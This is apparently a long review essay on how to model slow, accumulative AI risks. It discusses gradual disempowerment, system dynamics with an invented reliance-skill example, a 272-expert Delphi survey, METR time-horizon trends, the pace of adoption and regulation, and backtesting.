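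*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows how much can be lost when a slow harm is modelled as a chain of events. It describes gradual loss of control as a non-linear process that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. But it models this process as a simple sequence in which capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. The sequence suggests a sensible intervention, which is to protect people's incomes. It leaves out how unemployed people would vote and what companies would do when their customers ran out of money.

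### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. On the *decisive* route, one extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

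The disruptions start in separate places, spread through connected systems and amplify one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can easily break into household devices. A cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. In a healthier society, the same blackout might have caused serious damage without leading to collapse.

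Kasirzadeh cites real cases for the individual links. Greek opposition politicians had their phones hacked, and Pegasus spyware was used against civil society groups in Poland. Studies have found that people censor themselves when they think they are under surveillance. One trading error can set off a series of automated trades, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. These cases support the links separately, but none shows several kinds of damage building up together until a whole society fails, which is the distinctive part of the argument.

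One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, because the same connections helped people develop and distribute vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, and replies that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring and simulation could make it manageable. Until someone does that work, the theory is hard to use for prediction, because without an estimate of the breaking point, a run of minor crises could mean either that society is weakening or that it is coping.

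### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot work without people's labour and thought. A government funded by taxes on wages has good reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

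The effects could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that profit lobbying against limits on automation. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of the future in which people stay well off but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In their extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and many people cannot meet their basic needs.

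Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. During that time, machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The researchers think AI could break this pattern by taking over nearly all cognitive work at once.

The 60% figure shows that the economy has continued to depend on people's work. It is weaker evidence that this dependence protected them, because over the same century American women gained the vote, and Black citizens in the South became able to use theirs, without any matching change in labour's share.

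A better test would be a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has seen this dependence disappear, but some oil-rich states come fairly close, because they can finance themselves from exports that few workers produce. Political scientists have long debated whether oil makes governments less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive when a government depends less on workers' taxes. But Norway still needs its people's labour for almost everything except oil.

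### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues expect readers to object that people would notice the process and stop it. They reply that the pressures on each system spill over into the others, so companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and the public who might restrain them. They also argue that anyone who held back from using AI would lose out to those who used it.

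Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both this argument and Kasirzadeh's use only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Resistance could begin before the harm does, because people act on what they expect, as customers do when a rumour starts a run on a bank. Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, for example, protects workers more strongly than the United States does.

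Jedlička overstates how far the two arguments ignore resistance. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose their leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers. The historical cases also help Jedlička less than they first appear to because, as Jedlička acknowledges, the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. They show that people resist, but the two sides disagree mainly about whether the resistance would be strong enough and come early enough, which verbal argument alone cannot settle.

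### Loops, stocks and delays

A *causal-loop diagram* helps to state the disagreement precisely. The modeller joins the variables with arrows. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two variables change in the same direction and a minus sign if they change in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is *reinforcing*, meaning that it amplifies a change in any of its variables. A loop with an odd number is *balancing*, meaning that it counteracts the change.

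For example, more automation brings higher profits, which pay for more lobbying, which leads to more automation. This loop is reinforcing because it has no minus signs. More automation also brings more job losses, which lead to more protests, which reduce automation. This second loop is balancing because it has one minus sign. Kulveit and colleagues stress the first loop and Jedlička stresses the second, but a complete diagram would contain both.

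The diagram cannot show which loop will have the stronger effect. *System dynamics*, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s, adds equations that a computer can use to work this out. A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, like the water in a bath. A *flow* is the rate at which a stock changes, like the speed at which water enters from the tap or leaves through the drain. Skill, trust and wealth can be stocks. A *delay* is the time between a cause and its effect, such as the years it takes to train a doctor.

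### A loop between reliance and skill

Suppose, with invented figures, that the members of a profession leave 20% of their cases to AI and could handle 90% of all cases correctly without it. These two stocks are their reliance and their skill. Each year they change as follows, in percentage points:

change in skill = 2 − (reliance ÷ 10)

change in reliance = (90 − skill) ÷ 2

Training and ordinary practice add two points of skill a year, while lack of practice removes one point a year for every ten points of reliance on AI. When skill falls below 90, people rely on AI more, which lowers their skill further. The loop is reinforcing because it has two negative links. With reliance at 20 and skill at 90, both stay constant. Then a better AI tool comes out and reliance jumps to 30.

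The table shows what happens next, and what happens if the profession adds training worth another three points of skill a year.

| | | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Skill | 90 | 84 | 73 | 44 |
| | Reliance | 30 | 35 | 58 | 100 |
| Extra training from year 5 | Skill | 90 | 84 | 90 | 94 |
| | Reliance | 30 | 35 | 43 | 39 |
| Extra training from year 8 | Skill | 90 | 84 | 79 | 70 |
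| | Reliance | 30 | 35 | 57 | 89 |

Without extra training, skill falls by less than six points in the first five years, a drop that managers could easily miss. It falls by 11 points in the next five years and by 29 in the five after that. Training that takes effect in year 5 stops the decline. But if the profession decides on training in year 5 and needs three years to set it up, the same programme holds skill steady for only a couple of years. Skill then falls again because reliance has already grown too much.

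In this example, the extra training works only if it begins by year 5. If people's reliance responded half as strongly to their loss of skill, training that began in year 7 would still work. The deadline therefore depends on the strength of this response, which researchers would have to measure. They could estimate how reliance affects skill by regularly testing how well professionals work without AI. How loss of skill affects reliance is harder to isolate, because people would use the tools more anyway as they improve.

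The example also leaves out clients who complain about mistakes and the possibility that AI becomes good enough for the lost skill to hardly matter. A modeller could add both, but each new feedback loop needs its own numbers, and with enough loops a model can produce almost any future. Kasirzadeh recommends system dynamics as a next step for studying accumulative risk, but acknowledges that nobody knows how different kinds of feedback interact.

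### Asking 272 experts

If nobody can measure the links, researchers can still ask specialists how bad they expect the harm to be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run from MIT and the University of Queensland. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. These included weapons and AI systems with goals of their own, as well as slower harms such as overreliance on AI, loss of human agency and rising inequality.

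For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Saeri and colleagues described each level in ten areas of harm so that the experts could rate intangible harms on the same scale as deaths and financial losses. Four of the ten areas appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
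|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
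| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Comparing such different risks requires a shared scale, but this one puts interference in an election on the same level as a loss of $10,000, and a leak of two million people's data on the same level as hundreds of thousands of deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to being as bad as 100 million deaths than one million.

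The experts gave every rating under two assumptions about policy. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept this description short to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

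Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest estimates were about 21% for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, followed by 18% for the concentration of power. Pragmatic mitigations lowered all the estimates, but none fell below 5%, and five risks stayed above 10%. Two were dangerous capabilities and weapons. The other three were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, all of which can build up without a single event that anyone could prevent.

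These percentages are easy to misread. A loss of $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output, so changes in employment could reach the financial threshold for catastrophe long before causing harm comparable to a million deaths. The panellists were also specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, so the ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

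Even the ranking may understate slow harms. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not have captured everything the experts cared about, and that its thresholds are easier to picture for attacks than for gradual social change. The five-year limit may also lower the ratings of slow harms. In the invented example above, an expert who looked only at the first five years would have seen skill fall by six points and rated the harm as minor.

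### Why not combine the probabilities?

A reader who sees 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe each will want to know the chance that at least one of them happens. If the risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the answer would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If all 18 catastrophes always happened together, it would be 10%. The study cannot show which value between these figures is right, because nobody asked the experts about combinations. The research team's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) warns against calculating a single overall figure because the risks are not independent, the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

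The 24 items overlap considerably. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, that would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Some items are also causes of others. A race between developers, for example, is listed because it could lead them to release unsafe systems, which would then cause the harm. A causal diagram would put the race near the beginning and the harm near the end, but in a list the same catastrophe is counted under both.

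The way the study collected its answers creates a further obstacle. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. Multiplying the averages would combine the beliefs of different groups into an overall estimate that may not match any expert's view.

### Whose knowledge enters?

Of the 211 panel members who gave their region, 79% came from Europe or North America, two came from Africa, and three came from Latin America and the Caribbean. About two thirds of the panel were men, and most members worked at universities or other research organisations. Members needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A teacher who had watched pupils stop writing for themselves or a union organiser in a call centre would not have qualified unless they also worked on AI policy.

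The panel judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but neither group took part in the ratings. Their absence matters more for the list of harms and the severity scale than for the probabilities. The list and the scale depend on what people value, and AI specialists have no special authority on whether losing one's privacy is worse than losing $10,000. The probabilities are less affected because being vulnerable to a harm doesn't make someone good at forecasting it.

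Scenario builders in computing involve the public more often, though usually to a limited extent. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers from the past decade that used scenarios to explore new technologies. In 21 papers, participants only ranked or commented on what they were given, and in 19 of those, experts alone had written the scenarios. Participants could change the researchers' scenarios in 13 papers and helped to create them in 17. They controlled the whole process in only five. In one of these, an indigenous community in Namibia and Angola discussed the technology it wanted during walks through its own villages. Three papers involved no participants.

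Barnett and colleagues did not test whether participation made the scenarios more accurate. A clearer benefit of participation is that it can identify harms the organisers had not thought of, but this has to happen early. For example, none of the six axes in the UK government's 2026 update of its scenarios measures trust, loneliness or dependence on AI, so the process that generated the five futures did not look for ones in which these effects are decisive.

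System dynamics offers a practical way to divide the work between specialists and non-specialists, because people can draw a causal-loop diagram without knowing any mathematics. A bank's customers, for example, know whether they still answer when the bank calls and what would make them stop. That is enough to add a causal link that a panel of specialists might have left out. Asking the same customers for the probability of global democratic collapse would add little to a model.

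## What changes when the technology moves faster than the evidence?

A bank's customers can explain why they stopped answering the phone, and their reasons will probably still hold in a few years. Their ability to recognise a cloned voice may not last as long, because the voices keep improving. Models of AI need both kinds of evidence, but a study of how well people recognise cloned voices can be out of date before publication.

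### Different speeds

AI's abilities change fastest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

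Firms change more slowly. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Laws take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Electricity grids are slower still. The International Energy Agency says new lines often take 5 to 15 years to plan and build.

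| | Recent pace | Change in two years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks AI can complete | Length doubles every 3.6 months | About 100 times longer |
| EU firms using AI | Up by about half in a year | A little more than double |
| Law | 40 months for the EU's AI Act | Part of one law |
| Electricity grids | 5 to 15 years for a new line | Part of one line |
| World population | Grows by just under 1% a year | Up by less than 2% |
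| Climate | Warms by about a quarter of a degree a decade | About 0.05°C warmer |

Environmental researchers developed many of their methods for subjects near the bottom of the table. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways took six years to develop, during which the world's population grew by about 7%. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double 20 times in six years, a million-fold increase. An AI project that took as long would describe systems that people had long stopped using.

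### What a hundredfold increase means

The figure for software tasks comes from a short calculation:

growth during a study = 2^(length of study ÷ doubling time) = 2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100

The best public models can now complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. If the trend held, by the end of a two-year study starting today, AI could complete tasks that take about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. GO-Science estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has already grown 180-fold in about two years, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

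The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At the seven months that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, the increase over two years would be only 11-fold. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a 10% change in either direction would move the two-year increase to about 65-fold or 170-fold.

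A task's difficulty for AI does not always rise in proportion to the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. GO-Science's figures include a rise from 4 minutes to 30, a 7.5-fold increase that may have needed little improvement in ability.

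A longer time horizon also doesn't increase useful work proportionally. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) pointed out that some jobs are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, while the usual time horizon is measured at 50%. If AI needs help half as often, people may still spend more than half as much time helping, because the remaining failures are harder to fix. The note also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a system that can handle ten-hour programming tasks could handle only 6- to 15-minute tasks of this kind.

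Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower starting level. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

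Records from AI companies show how much the setting matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is therefore probably no more than about four hours on this work, far below METR's 27 hours. Within the company, the rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

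Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success. On real work, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates. Part of this gap comes from the way people time the tasks. An expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside the company. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict, and the way people time tasks cannot easily explain that slower growth.

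### How published work has aged

GO-Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. For the new edition, it rewrote the evidence completely but kept the critical uncertainties broadly the same. For example, it was still useful to ask how widely people would have access to advanced AI, although the answers from 2023 were out of date. Modellers can therefore reuse a list of drivers for much longer than the numbers attached to it.

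Hobbs and colleagues published the OECD's four paths for AI progress in February 2026, using evidence available up to October 2025, but their ratings of current AI described the systems of late 2024. At the seven-month doubling time they assumed, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about fourfold in the 14 months before publication, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months it would have grown about 15-fold. The ratings may be less outdated than this suggests, because a system can improve a great deal without moving up a level on a five-point scale.

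Forecasts can look outdated even sooner. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, though with a very wide range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original forecast. But METR had added longer and harder tasks in the meantime, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Cotra was right in January or in March.

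Researchers can rerun a trial when its result becomes outdated, but only while enough people are still willing to work without the technology. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers did not want to do some of their work without AI. They held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, which biased the comparison.

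### The evidence dilemma

The United Nations General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists in 2025 to assess AI. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an *evidence dilemma* for policymakers. If they make important decisions about AI before they have enough evidence, they may restrict something harmless or require a precaution that doesn't work. If they wait for the evidence, the harm may happen first, or people may come to depend so much on the technology that it is hard to change.

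The panel's figures show how quickly evidence goes out of date. In July, it reported that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. METR's November figure for the doubling time was already under four months.

Waiting for stronger evidence is riskier when people cannot undo the harm. A school that buys a poor AI tutor can cancel the contract after a year, but a government cannot take back the weights of a dangerous AI model once thousands of people have downloaded them. It therefore makes sense to demand strong evidence before banning the tutor, but to accept weaker evidence as grounds for testing the model before its release.

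Faster research would solve only part of the problem. If a perfect study of AI risk had appeared on the day the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the law would still have taken 40 months to come into force.

The panel recommends continuously measuring how AI systems behave after release, using incident reports and anonymised usage data. It considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. The panel's position is reasonable for harms that begin small and become visible early, such as fraud, but monitoring after release helps much less when the first case of a harm is a catastrophe.

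### Which speed decides the outcome?

Two influential publications from April 2025 disagree about how quickly AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that large economic and social effects will take decades. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams jointly describe where they agree and disagree.

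Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products built on it, their early use, and people's later adaptation to them. A better model speeds up the first stage. It does not do the work of the last stage, in which a hospital, for example, may have to retrain its staff, reorganise its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

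*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, replies that AI may soon be improving itself. It expects this self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems that overturn today's assumptions about what AI cannot do. The process would happen inside a few companies that use their own tools as soon as the tools work, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay it.

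Data on adoption give some support to both sides. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel, whereas the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users. But weekly users include people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe, so the total is weak evidence of whether employers have changed how they work. In 2024, only about a third of teachers used AI. Use varies widely even at OpenAI, where in October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

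Employment figures are mixed too. The UN panel reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only one age group, so some of the difference may come from who the researchers studied.

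The strongest evidence for a self-improvement loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, whose main results thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as in the previous year and a half. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, which would put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

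Narayanan objects that people can hand tasks to AI without making faster progress. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. METR measured how fast the models improved rather than how many tasks people delegated, which partly answers this objection. But it measured improvement with an index of benchmark scores, so Narayanan's doubt about whether such gains lead to better outcomes still applies.

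The loop can keep going without more people or money only if each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large, and faster progress alone does not mean that this will happen. Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Forecasts that assume ever-faster growth are also very sensitive to details. METR points out in its January note that changing one hard-to-measure setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

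The relevant speed depends on how many people and organisations have to change before an effect occurs, so a modeller doesn't have to settle the whole dispute. National productivity rises only when thousands of firms reorganise their work, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies strongly to it. Faster AI research requires changes at only a handful of companies, and a damaging cyberattack may need only one criminal group. A risk model that used the average firm's adoption rate for all three would predict the attack far too late.

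The two sides still disagree about what happens if AI research accelerates sharply. The AI Futures Project thinks AI would then be able to overcome the obstacles that slow its adoption. Narayanan expects people to remain essential for work that is hard to specify as a task. Current adoption data cannot settle the disagreement, because they come from systems that still leave such work to people.

### The precedent of solar power

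*The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig et al., 2017) showed that climate-economy models had consistently underestimated the growth of solar power, a fast-moving technology. The modellers had allowed too little for falling costs and for government support, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collects 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, it would have fallen by less than a quarter over the decade, but it fell by about 80%.

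Some models set a minimum price for solar power or limited how quickly it could spread. These assumptions reinforce each other. If solar power is too expensive in a model, little of it gets built, so manufacturers gain little experience and the price stays high.

Way and colleagues used past data to estimate how costs fall as production grows. Under *Wright's law*, each doubling of the total amount ever produced reduces the cost by a fixed percentage, about 20% for solar panels. They gave a range of possible costs instead of a single path. Earlier researchers had tested this kind of forecast on historical data for more than 50 technologies.

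For AI, a cap on the share of tasks worth automating could have the same effect as a minimum price for solar power. A model that kept Acemoglu's 23% for ten years would rule out AI becoming cheaper and more widely useful. A modeller can avoid this by letting the cap rise with capability and showing how much the result changes.

But people chose solar power as an example after they knew how it turned out. Nuclear power did not become steadily cheaper, so a model that assumed rapid cost reductions for it would have been too optimistic. Solar power also shows how slowly a large system can change. Its price had been falling for decades, yet in 2024 it still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, according to the energy research group Ember. The modellers badly misjudged the technology, but it would also have been a mistake to expect cheap panels to transform the grid within a few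 years.

### Labelling evidence by capability

Researchers usually label a trial with its date, but a record of which AI system people used, what it could do and how they used it would often be more useful. SaferAI already uses key risk indicators to tie its estimates to capability, and the OECD's capability levels could serve the same purpose.

Researchers could also test several levels of AI in one trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that one group uses a model with a time horizon of one hour and saves 20% of its time, while another uses a model with a horizon of eight hours and saves 32%. Eight hours is three doublings from one hour, so each doubling adds four percentage points. When a 16-hour model arrives, the first estimate of its time savings would be 36%. Researchers could not have made this estimate from a trial of the one-hour model alone.

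The new estimate is still an extrapolation, and it would miss a sudden jump in value when AI's work first becomes good enough to use without repairs. Tests can also become too easy. The UN panel notes that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, which leaves little room to distinguish better systems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks in January, but it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours and had estimated the rest.

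A capability level does not describe the people who use the system. An AI voice that fools a bank's customers in 2026 may fool fewer of them in 2028, once they have heard many fakes and the bank has learned to call back. Researchers therefore need to record the date and place along with the capability level.

### Separating fast and slow variables

A modeller can also treat variables differently according to how fast they change. Population and the electricity grid can be held constant in an estimate for next year. For 2060, the modeller has to let them change, but can compare several levels that AI's abilities might eventually reach instead of projecting them month by month. Adoption and law change at speeds between these extremes and usually need their own equations.

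Suppose AI can do 20% of the work in an economy and 10% of firms use it, so it affects 2% of all work. Two years later, AI can do 80% of the work and 20% of firms use it. It now affects 16% of all work, mostly because AI has improved. From then on, better AI can raise that share by at most a quarter, from 16% to 20%, while wider adoption could raise it fivefold, to 80%. Adoption, which changes more slowly, matters more as capability approaches its limit, so a good survey of firms would improve the estimate more than further benchmark results would.

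This approach works badly when the variables strongly affect each other. Firms may adopt AI faster because it has become more reliable, and AI that helps engineers plan power lines could speed up something the model treats as fixed. A modeller who assumed that AI research would always advance at its current pace would rule out *AI 2027* without examining the evidence for it. The model therefore needs to link its separate parts, even if nobody knows exactly how strong the links are.

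### Living reviews and expiry dates

Medical researchers keep some reviews of evidence, called *living reviews*, up to date by regularly searching for new studies and adding them as they appear. The UN panel plans something similar, with short reports on fast-moving subjects between its annual ones. The next annual report will inform an intergovernmental meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. At the rate METR currently estimates, time horizons would grow about sevenfold in the ten months between the two reports, so the short reports may be more useful than the annual one for estimating capability.

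A living review can only include finished studies. If a trial takes two years, adding it to the review within a week saves little time. Repeated updates also increase the risk of finding an effect that does not exist. If researchers test accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% significance level, that risk rises to nearly one in five. They can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each test.

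Modellers can also give each parameter an expiry date. If they can say how much AI could improve before the number became unreliable, they can calculate how long it should last:

shelf life = doubling time × log₂(growth in capability that the parameter can tolerate)

A number that stays usable until AI time horizons have quadrupled would last two doublings, or about seven months at the current rate. One that stays usable until they have grown tenfold would last a year. A baseline crime rate from before criminals used AI does not depend on AI's abilities, so it could last much longer. A modeller often has to guess how much time horizons can grow before a number stops being usable, though a trial that tests several AI models would provide some evidence.

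A fixed date for reviewing a parameter can be too late if a much better system comes out next month, and too early if progress stalls. It would be safer to review the parameter on its expiry date or when a new system passes a chosen score, whichever comes first. SaferAI's network can take in a new score immediately, but the curve that connects scores to harm still relies on experts' earlier judgements, so the curve needs an expiry date too.

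An expired parameter also needs a replacement, which may not exist. If modellers delete it, the risk may drop out of the total, and if they keep it unchanged, the expiry date serves no purpose. Until new evidence arrives, they can keep the old value as a starting point and widen its range. For example, a success rate of 2% with a range of 1 to 4% might become a range of 0.5 to 8%. Modellers could then run the model across that range to see whether the decision changes.

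## How can such models be checked?

Widening the range of an old estimate accounts for added uncertainty but doesn't show whether the original estimate was sound. To find that out, a modeller can check the inputs, the causal structure and the predictions, and a model can pass one of these checks while failing another. A fraud model might contain accurate figures for scam calls and average losses but assume that victims pay because a cloned voice fooled them, when most pay because the caller knows their account details. Its prediction of next year's losses could still be right if voice cloning and data theft were growing at the same pace. But a bank that used the model to choose its defences would buy voice detectors, which wouldn't address the main reason victims pay.

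Only some of these checks work for scenarios without probabilities. Researchers can verify the facts a scenario starts from, and can use methods such as cross-impact balance to test whether its assumptions are consistent with each other. But events cannot prove GO-Science's Open Frontier wrong, because GO-Science never said how likely it was. A set of scenarios can fail if the future falls outside all of them. If a scenario includes dates and quantities, readers can also measure how far off it was, but not whether its writers were overconfident.

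### Testing a model on the past

*Backtesting* checks a model's predictions without waiting for future events. The modeller gives the model only the information available at some past date and compares its output with what happened next. For example, a fraud model could use data up to 2022 to estimate losses in 2025. If the model gives 80% confidence ranges, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them.

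Backtests can easily make a model look more accurate than it is, because the modeller knows how things turned out and may have chosen the drivers to fit. The problem is worse with simulated experts. If a language model was trained in 2026, its training data probably includes reports of the losses of 2025, and telling it to ignore them may not work.

*Holding back cases* is a partial remedy. Before building the model, the researcher sets some cases aside and uses them only for the test. With 20 documented scams, that might mean building on 15 and testing on five. If the model correctly predicts whether the victim paid in all five, it has matched a result that coin tosses would produce only once in 32 attempts. The test is easy if the five scams come from the same compound as the other 15. Using scams from another country or a later year shows whether the model works in new conditions.

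Insurers can check a flood model against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues report that AI risk modellers have nothing similar, even for cyberattacks, where the evidence is best. One problem is that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, as they do for fraud. The FBI counted $893 million of AI-linked losses in 2025, while the Consumer Federation of America's adjusted figure is $6.3 billion. A model that had predicted $2.4 billion would be far too high by the first figure and far too low by the second.

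Incident records also often omit AI's role. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't mention it, even when other sources have confirmed it. As a result, a modeller can test an estimate of total harm but not the share attributed to AI.

The baseline is also disappearing, because fewer attacks will be made without AI as criminals build it into their ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only in trials with recruited participants. Even that may get harder, since METR has already had trouble finding software developers willing to work without AI. Modellers could keep using a baseline from 2023, but defences have changed since then, so the comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effect of those changes.

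### Checks that don't need a disaster

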